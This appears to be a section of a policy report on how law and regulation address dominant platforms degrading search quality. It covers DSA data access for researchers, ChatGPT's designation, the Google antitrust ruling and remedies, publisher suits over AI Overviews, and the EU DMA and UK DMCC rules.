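Regulators have the strongest powers to obtain evidence of intent. Article 40(3) of the EU's Digital Services Act, in the final wording reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the largest platforms and search engines to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms on request. The law firm Freshfields says Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms. Officials could use these powers to ask which versions a company tested and why it rejected a better one, provided the question relates to a duty in the Act.

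Article 40(4) lets researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain data that is not public. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of such data that closely match the five questions. They include advertising prices, the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users, and changelogs, which are dated records of what staff altered. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify refusing a request, but they may lead the regulator to set stricter conditions, such as having researchers work inside a secure system from which they cannot copy data.

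Researchers had obtained nothing through this route by mid-September 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that they had filed almost 50 requests by May. One team applied for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator, which oversees TikTok, replied in February that the application failed five of seven criteria (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026). Among other things, the team had not justified the data and period it wanted in enough detail.

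That criterion is hard to meet when applicants do not know what data exists. The rules require companies to publish catalogues of their data, but *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports a talk in which the researcher Katrin Weller called the catalogues highly superficial. Applicants must also show that they are studying a systemic risk. This would be harder for someone investigating hotel listings than for someone investigating lost news traffic, who can point to media pluralism, which the Act names as a concern.

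AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism* describes the group's pending request, filed in late October 2025, for figures on how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stop after reading the AI summary. Those figures would measure publishers' losses. To learn the effect on readers, researchers would need to ask for Google's own tests of the summaries.

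#### ChatGPT joins the list

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time it had designated an AI assistant in its own right. The extra duties apply only from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so they had produced no audit or research data by late 2026.

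Their reach is uncertain too. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. In many conversations, ChatGPT never searches the web. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission has not decided this. They also expect that OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in its risk assessment, which is relevant to its promise to keep advertisers from influencing answers.

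### Fewer ways to look from outside

While these official routes were slowly opening, companies closed several unofficial ones. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that X ended free access to its data for academics in 2023, and that in 2024 Meta shut CrowdTangle, a tool journalists and researchers used to follow how posts spread. Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce report on data access. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarises the report's conclusion that researchers still face significant barriers.

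The EU also gives researchers a right to data that anyone can see on a platform, under Article 40(12). The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, found that in the first year companies stalled requests, used inconsistent forms and supplied poor data. When a company removes an advertisement for breaking the law or its own rules, the Act requires the public archive of advertisements to leave out the content and the names of the advertiser and the payer. Researchers then can't use the archive to check whether the same fraudster advertised again.

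Collecting a platform's data without permission can lead to a ban or a lawsuit. Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021 after they asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political ads they saw. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in 2023 over research that relied partly on scraping (automated copying of pages). A federal judge dismissed the case the next year and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, which collects and sells search results, alleging that it got around Google's technical protections.

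These companies have legitimate reasons for some restrictions. Scrapers can expose personal data, overload servers and resell other people's work, and after the Cambridge Analytica scandal Facebook had good cause to be wary of academic projects. But the restrictions also hinder honest auditors. Even a lawsuit that the company loses can use up a small group's money and discourage others from attempting audits.

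### Should companies have to keep experiment logs?

Researchers consulted on the EU's access rules asked for data on A/B tests, Weller said, and the Commission's list of examples includes such data. But researchers can obtain it only if companies have kept it. The Act requires companies to preserve the documents behind their risk assessments, and those documents need not include every test of a ranking or layout.

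A stronger rule would require the largest companies to record each experiment on live users in a standard form and show the record to a regulator on request. The record would give the dates, the share of users affected, the changes in quality, revenue and running costs, the decision, the reason for it and who approved it. These fields follow the five questions, and an honest company should already know most of the answers.

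Storing the log would cost almost nothing. If a company runs 15,000 experiments a year and each entry takes 100 kilobytes, a year's log would take up 1.5 gigabytes. Reading it would cost far more, because at two hours an entry a regulator would need 30,000 hours, or about 18 full-time staff for one company. A sensible regulator would read only the cases in which the company launched a version that lowered quality and raised revenue, plus a random sample. If that came to 300 entries, one person could read them in about four months.

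Some of those entries would be false alarms. If none of the 15,000 experiments had any real effect, random error would still produce a statistically significant fall in quality in about 375 of them, at the usual threshold. About nine of those would also show a significant rise in revenue, if the errors in the two measures were unrelated. One suspicious entry therefore proves little, but a series of them from the same team would need an explanation.

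A log of separate experiments could also miss a slow decline that happens in many small steps, as Google's advertising price increases did. A company can detect the total effect by keeping a small group of users on the old version for a year and comparing them with everyone else. Regulators could ask for that result too.

Trade secrets are a serious but manageable objection. Rivals would learn a lot from a list of failed experiments, and spammers even more from details of the ranking. But the entries do not need to include the ranking formula, and they can stay on the company's own servers. To prevent later rewriting, the company could send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the log each month, as in an oblivious audit.

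The most worrying risk is that companies will stop measuring quality, or measure it badly, because the results could be used against them. The court's use of Google's 2020 experiments, to which Moulton objected, gives engineers a reason to run fewer tests. A rule could reduce this risk by treating a test as harmless in itself and examining only what the company launched afterwards. It could also require a few basic measures, such as sessions per user and blind ratings of a fixed sample of queries, so that a company gains nothing by avoiding measurement. Most companies would keep some measurements anyway, since they can't run a search engine without knowing whether people find what they want.

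Logs would have been little help in the cases about leverage. Facebook's block in Australia was a policy decision carried out in hours, and X's five-second delay may have needed only one engineer. Investigators of such decisions depend on messages, and a duty to preserve messages is hard to enforce. American brokers have long had to keep their business communications, yet since 2021 regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion because their staff discussed business on WhatsApp and other private apps.

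## Does the law forbid a dominant firm to make its product worse?

Even if investigators found an experiment in which quality fell and revenue rose, and a message from the manager who chose the worse version for the money, that evidence alone would probably not prove a breach of US antitrust law. European and British law go further, but mostly by requiring a platform to treat other companies fairly, which it can do while still serving its readers badly.

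### Monopoly power is not an offence in the United States

Section 2 of the Sherman Act makes it illegal to monopolise a market. The Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024) explains that a plaintiff must prove both monopoly power and exclusionary conduct. A company may lawfully hold a monopoly that it won with a better product, but it breaks the law if it gains or keeps one by shutting rivals out. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) defines exclusionary conduct as conduct "other than competition on the merits" that reasonably appears capable of contributing significantly to a monopoly.

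Judge Mehta used Google's 2020 experiment only as evidence of monopoly power. The Supreme Court ruled in 1946 that the power to raise prices at will is proof of a monopoly, even if the company never uses it. Because people pay nothing for search, Mehta applied this reasoning to quality. He cited the small loss of revenue and Google's admission that it did not consider which competitor users might go to. He compared this with Microsoft's setting the price of Windows without considering its rivals' prices, which an appeals court thought only a monopolist could do. He concluded that the ability to worsen a product "without concern of losing consumers" is also proof of monopoly power.

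That conclusion is about what Google could do, so it would stand even if the company had never made search worse outside a test. But proof that Google did make search worse would not show that it had excluded rivals. A monopolist that makes its own product worse usually helps its rivals by giving users a reason to leave. Similarly, the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that merely charging monopoly prices is not unlawful, because the prospect of charging them encourages companies to take risks and innovate.

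The quality experiment was also a small part of the case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called the direct evidence of monopoly power limited and relied mainly on Google's 89.2 percent share of searches and the obstacles facing newcomers. The court did not accept Google's steady spending on research as a defence, since even a monopolist can gain by innovating if that delays its competitors. The Justice Department says that, on appeal, Google disputes that general search is a separate market but not that it has monopoly power in that market. The appeals judges may therefore never rule on whether a quality experiment can prove monopoly power.

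Degradation did count against Google when Mehta listed the worsening of its text advertisements among the harmful effects of its exclusive contracts with browser and phone companies. The contracts broke the law, and the worse advertisements helped show the harm they did. If Google had made the same changes without the contracts, the government would have needed another exclusionary act to sue over.

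### When a worse product shuts out rivals

American judges sometimes condemn a change to a product, but they start out sceptical of such claims. In the 2001 Microsoft case, the appeals court that is now considering Google's appeal warned against second-guessing a dominant company's designs, but still held two of Microsoft's choices unlawful. Microsoft had left its browser, Internet Explorer, off the list of programs that Windows users could remove, and had mixed the browser's code with Windows code so that deleting it would damage Windows. Both choices discouraged computer makers from installing a rival browser, and Microsoft had no good reason for either. The court accepted a third choice, which made Windows override a user's preferred browser in some situations, because Microsoft gave technical reasons that the government did not rebut.

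Internal records decided a similar case about medical equipment. C. R. Bard altered its biopsy gun so that other companies' needles no longer fit, and one of its documents showed that the change did not improve performance. In 1998 an appeals court upheld a jury's antitrust verdict against Bard. Courts are much more lenient when a change improves the product. In a 2010 case about devices that measure blood oxygen, a different appeals court held that an improved design is lawful even if it harms rivals, and refused to weigh the benefit against the harm.

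A search company could therefore break American law by making its results worse if the change offered users nothing and kept competitors out. Proving the harm to competitors has been the harder part. In January 2013 the Federal Trade Commission closed an investigation into whether Google favoured its own services, after concluding that the changes could plausibly be seen as improvements. A group of states later accused Google of using its results page against specialised search sites such as Expedia and Yelp. Judge Amit Mehta rejected this claim before trial in 2023 because the states had not shown harm to competition in the markets they had described. He later held that such sites do not compete in the market for general search. A company can therefore rank a travel site low, even if users would prefer it, without reducing competition among search engines.

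The states also lost a claim about SA360, Google's tool for buying advertisements on several search engines. They complained that Google had refused to support Microsoft's advertising features as fully as its own. Mehta held that Google was not liable under the Sherman Act for that refusal. American courts seldom make a company help its competitors, and this reluctance also limits claims against a platform that withholds content.

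### Testing a market by lowering its quality

Before a court can measure a company's power, it usually has to decide which products compete with one another. Economists ask whether a single company that owned every product in a group could profitably raise the price by a small, lasting amount, usually 5 percent. Suppose 1,000 people buy a product for $10 and it costs $6 to make. Raising the price to $10.50 lifts the profit on each sale from $4 to $4.50, so the increase is profitable if at least 889 customers stay. If more than 111 would leave, the products they would switch to belong in the market too.

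The usual test for defining a market asks whether a price rise of about 5 percent would be profitable, which doesn't work for a free product because 5 percent of zero is zero. Economists and regulators have therefore proposed asking whether a small but significant and lasting fall in quality would be profitable. The EU's General Court accepted this version in 2022, when it upheld most of the European Commission's decision against Google over Android. It held that regulators do not need to set a precise figure for the fall in quality. The 2023 US merger guidelines also allow the test to use a worsening of terms other than price.

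The main difficulty is that quality has no natural unit. Everyone agrees on what a 5 percent price increase means, but people can dispute how many wrong results are as bad as a slower page. The Justice Department argued that Google must have monopoly power because it offered less privacy than the search engine DuckDuckGo without losing users. Judge Mehta was not persuaded, because nobody had supplied a framework for judging whether Google's privacy was too weak. People also differ in what they want. A search engine that stores less about its users may give them poorer results, and some people may prefer better results to more privacy.

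The test could also mislead if applied to Google's 2020 experiment. Google's revenue fell slightly, and nothing suggests that the worse ranking saved enough money to make up for it. The test would therefore find that the cut in quality was unprofitable, which would suggest that people have good substitutes for search engines. But Google measured only its own loss, while a single owner of every search engine would also keep the people who moved from Google to Bing. The result would also mislead if Google had already cut quality as far as was profitable. Economists call the equivalent mistake about prices the Cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 case in which the Supreme Court accepted other wrapping materials as competitors of cellophane, whose price may already have been at the monopoly level.

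Mehta avoided most of these problems by defining the market from practical evidence, such as how companies and users treat the products. The Justice Department's brief quotes Google's chief economist, who wrote in 2021 that if Google disappeared, "people would just switch to Bing". A remark like that is strong evidence of which products compete, and using it doesn't require measuring quality.

### What Mehta ordered in 2025

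In September 2025 Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided what Google had to do about its illegal conduct. His main aim was to let competitors improve until they offered users a better alternative. He refused most of the plaintiffs' requests that dealt directly with what users, advertisers and publishers receive.

| Proposal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
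| End exclusive contracts for search, Chrome and Google's AI apps | Ordered | Exclusivity was the violation |
| Give competitors some search data | Ordered, in a narrower form | Google had gained data through its illegal conduct |
| Publish material changes to advertising auctions | Ordered | Google could otherwise raise prices secretly |
| Ban payments for default placement | Refused | A ban could badly harm phone and browser companies |
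| Restore detailed query reports and exact keyword matching | Refused | No proof that this would help competition |
| Let publishers choose how Google uses their content | Refused | No connection with the illegal conduct |
| Ban self-preferencing | Refused | No legal or factual basis |

The remedy had little to do with quality. Mehta had found that Google degraded its advertisements partly by hiding search queries and taking away control over keywords. A year later he left both changes in place, because the test was now whether reversing them would help other companies compete.

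Under a six-year judgment, Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain data from its search index and some data on how people use its results. For five years it must also supply them with search results and text advertisements. In the first year a competitor may use Google's results for at most 40 percent of its queries, and the share then declines, so that it has to build its own search engine. AI companies can qualify if they plan to compete in search. A technical committee advises on who qualifies and how to protect the data, but nobody is assigned to check whether Google's own results get better or worse. According to PPC Land's *google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*, most of the judgment was due to take effect in mid-2026, 180 days after the court entered it.

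#### Why the payments matter

Mehta let Google keep paying to be the default search engine, although he accepted that phone and browser companies would be inclined to stay with Google because it could pay more than its rivals. Eight economists and legal and technology scholars, including Fiona Scott Morton of Yale, think allowing these payments defeats the remedy. Their *Brief of Economists and Legal & Technology Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026) relies on the principle that a monopolist earns more than competing companies do.

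Suppose Google earns 100 a year with no serious rival, and that Google and a newcomer would each earn 35 if they competed. Google would lose 65 if the newcomer got in, so it would pay up to 65 to prevent this. The newcomer would gain only 35 and couldn't match that, even if its search engine were just as good. The scholars propose a rule called "Pay for Half", which would let Google pay for default placement on only some of a partner's devices. The rest would be open to other search engines, and phone companies would keep part of their income.

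If the scholars are right, the remedies will do little to change what let Google worsen search. Better rivals restrain a company only if people use them, and in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people kept using Google until they were paid to try Bing. But Mehta wrote that he was prepared to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

#### The appeals

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked for a pause in the meantime, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department and a group of states appealed on 3 February, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026).

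Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it gave their users the best experience, and that Google won "fair and square" (MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). In a later filing, Google called it a "bedrock principle" that competition on the merits never breaks the antitrust laws (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). It also objects to sharing data and to the inclusion of AI companies. The Justice Department replies that Google maintained its position by locking rivals out of the defaults for years at a time, and notes that Mehta found no evidence that competing for default placement had led search engines to improve their quality.

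The government wants the appeals court to correct Mehta's refusal to ban payments for default placement. It argues that he had to make sure competition would recover before he considered the effects on phone companies. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* quotes the states' warning that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the proceeds of its past conduct. The government has given up on forcing a sale of Chrome.

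The D.C. Circuit had not scheduled oral argument when the Justice Department filed its final brief on 21 October. Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027. Meanwhile, they are fighting in Judge Mehta's court over how to carry out the remedies. Google accuses the government of demanding more than he ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

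### Content in exchange for traffic

Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in 2025 after losing visitors to AI Overviews. They argued that publishers had always let Google copy their pages in exchange for readers, and that Google was now using the same pages to answer questions itself. A publisher that refused to allow this risked becoming less visible in search results, according to PYMNTS's *US Judge Dismisses Publisher Antitrust Cases Against Google Over AI Search* (2026). The publishers' outside option in bargaining with Google was therefore to lose the readers it still sent them.

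Mehta also heard these cases and dismissed them on 30 September 2026. He reasoned that publishers could not claim Google had forced worse terms on them without an agreement whose terms Google could worsen. They had only an expectation that Google would send them traffic if they made their pages available for free. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) quotes him as saying that "an expectation is not an agreement". He described the arrangement as simply how a search engine works. He said he was not unsympathetic to publishers but that their problem might be better suited to Congress or regulators. In March, a federal court had also dismissed similar suits by two newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers.

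The ruling rejects only an antitrust theory. It does not settle any copyright question, and copyright protects a publisher's text whether or not anybody promised traffic. A publisher with a written contract might fare better. PYMNTS notes that the dispute over payment remains unresolved and cites reports that Google has begun paying roughly 100 publishers in a pilot for their contributions to its AI products.

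Chegg and Penske's claim concerned what Google owed them, so readers' interests were hardly at issue. They would have had the same legal difficulty even if Google's staff had known that an AI Overview left people worse informed than the pages it summarised.

### Europe: abuse and unequal treatment

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company to abuse its position. As in the United States, dominance itself is lawful. But the treaty's examples of abuse include conduct that harms customers directly, even if it excludes no rival, such as imposing unfair prices or trading conditions, or "limiting production, markets or technical development to the prejudice of consumers".

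That last phrase could cover a search engine that holds back quality. The European Court of Justice applied it to poor service in two rulings in 1991. One concerned Germany's public employment office, which had a legal monopoly on job placement but plainly could not meet the demand for recruiting executives. The other concerned a company that had exclusive rights to dock work in Genoa and refused to use modern equipment, which made unloading slower and more expensive. The state had granted both monopolies, so neither case closely resembles Google's. Regulators would also have to show what the better version was and why the company withheld it, and the company could offer a justification. The European Commission has brought few cases over direct harm to customers, and its competition cases against Google have mostly concerned rivals.

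In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own shopping comparison service prominently while its ranking formulas pushed rival services down. The Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024, but said that whether a dominant company breaks the law by favouring its own products depends on the circumstances. In December 2025 the Commission opened an Article 102 investigation into Google's use of publishers' content for AI answers, an issue similar to the one Chegg and Penske raised.

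Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission can avoid much of that argument about circumstances, because it does not have to show that consumers were harmed or that rivals lost business. Article 6(5) bans self-preferencing and requires a gatekeeper's ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026), which accompanied the July fine, applies the self-preferencing ban even to Google's translation services.

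A firm can satisfy an equal-treatment rule by making its product worse. Suppose a search page gives Google's hotel service a display worth 9 out of 10 to users and rival services a display worth 5. Google could comply by giving every service a 9 or by giving every service a 5. Users would strongly prefer the first, but both options treat the services equally.

#### Does the ban on degrading service cover everyone?

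Article 13(6) of the Digital Markets Act forbids a gatekeeper to "degrade the conditions or quality" of a designated service for people or businesses "who avail themselves of the rights or choices" in the Act. It also forbids making those rights or choices unduly difficult to use.

The rule applies most clearly when a user refuses to let a company combine their personal data across its services. The company may not punish the refusal with a worse service. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, allows the service to be worse only where the missing data directly causes the difference. An auditor could test this by comparing the service given to people who refused with the service given to people who agreed.

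Google's September 2026 layout has no such comparison group, because everyone in the region gets it. A hotel could still argue that Article 13(6) applies. Hotels are business users, Article 6(5) gives them a right to fair ranking, and their listings lost live prices when Google changed its page to comply. On this reading, a business uses that right simply by appearing in the results.

The wording fits a narrower reading better. To avail oneself of a right normally means to do something, such as refusing consent or choosing another app store, and the article protects people from suffering for doing it. No hotel asked for the September layout or could avoid it. The broad reading would also cause trouble for the Commission, because the equal treatment it demands may itself reduce quality, in which case Google would break one article by obeying another.

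Article 13(4) may be a better tool. It forbids any behaviour that undermines effective compliance with the Act, including through the design of a page, and it applies whether or not people have used a right. But it protects the purpose of the Act's other duties, and the purpose of Article 6(5) is fair treatment among companies. If Google removed live prices from hotels' own listings to discredit the law, the Commission would have to explain how that undermined fair ranking. Hotels mainly complain that the new page favours booking sites over them, while the ban on self-preferencing concerns Google's own services. The requirement that ranking conditions be fair may cover the complaint, but it is less specific.

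Under Article 8 of the Act, a gatekeeper can ask the Commission whether a planned measure would comply, and the Commission can specify measures itself. A written answer on live hotel prices would have settled much of the dispute over the September page.

### Britain: rules written for one company

The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA write separate requirements for each company it designates. The CMA designated Google for its search services in October 2025 and proposed several requirements in January 2026, two of which directly concern quality.

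The first requirement would make Google rank results fairly and be able to show the CMA that it does. It would cover AI Overviews and ordinary results, and give businesses an effective way to complain about their ranking. If the CMA enforced it by asking for experiment results, the CMA could obtain much of the evidence that outsiders lack. As with the European rule, though, the most likely complainants are businesses that have lost their position, and a ranking can be fair while the whole page gets worse.

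The other would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews without leaving ordinary search, the kind of choice Mehta had refused to order four months earlier. Google would also have to credit publishers properly in its AI answers. The choice would improve a publisher's outside option, but a small newspaper acting alone would gain less than it seems, because Google could summarise other newspapers instead. Readers could also lose if the most careful sources opt out.

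The CMA consulted on these proposals early in 2026 and can change them before imposing them, so the binding text may differ from the January version. The Act lets a company defend conduct that breaks a requirement by showing that the benefits to users outweigh the harm. Google could use that defence for a layout that people prefer but rivals dislike. Companies that break a requirement face fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover.

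### Which law fits which conduct

Consumer protection law covers some conduct that competition law misses, because it applies when a company misleads people. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive practices, and in 2013 the FTC warned search companies that users must be able to tell advertisements from organic results. Under EU law, it is always unfair to show search results without disclosing payments for higher product rankings. It is less clear whether an AI assistant's reply counts as a search result.

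Under these laws, a company's liability can also depend on what it has promised. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers after stating that they do not, it could face a claim for deception. A company that had promised nothing would be harder to sue over the same answers.

| Form of degradation | Law most likely to apply | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker organic results that raise advertising revenue | Article 102 in the EU | Few precedents; in the US, mainly evidence of monopoly power |
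| Advertisements disguised as organic results | Consumer protection law | A label can be lawful and easy to miss |
| A platform's own services ranked above better rivals | DMA Article 6(5) | Equal treatment can mean equally poor treatment |
| A worse page that the company blames on a law | DMA Article 13(4) or 13(6) | Neither clearly covers a worse page shown to everyone |
| News removed to put pressure on a government | News bargaining laws and levies | They can make a block costly but do not forbid it |
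| Scam advertisements left in place | Digital Services Act and consumer protection suits | Cases take years, and the motive is seldom tested |
| An AI model secretly weakened | Consumer protection and contract law | Users rarely notice, and the company may have promised little |
| Less information for advertisers | Sherman Act, as an effect of excluding rivals | Mehta refused to restore the information |

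The largest gap is in the United States, where a company can knowingly give users worse organic results without breaking any general rule, as long as it doesn't deceive them or exclude rivals. Members of Congress have introduced bills to stop large platforms favouring their own products, but these would cover only part of the gap.

A law regulating ranking itself would also have to survive the First Amendment. In 2014 a federal judge in New York dismissed a suit by writers who said the Chinese search engine Baidu had hidden their pro-democracy work from American users. The judge held that the Constitution protected Baidu's choice of political results, much as it protects a newspaper's choice of articles. Grimmelmann's test might have a better chance in court than a general duty to rank well, because it would punish dishonesty but not opinions.
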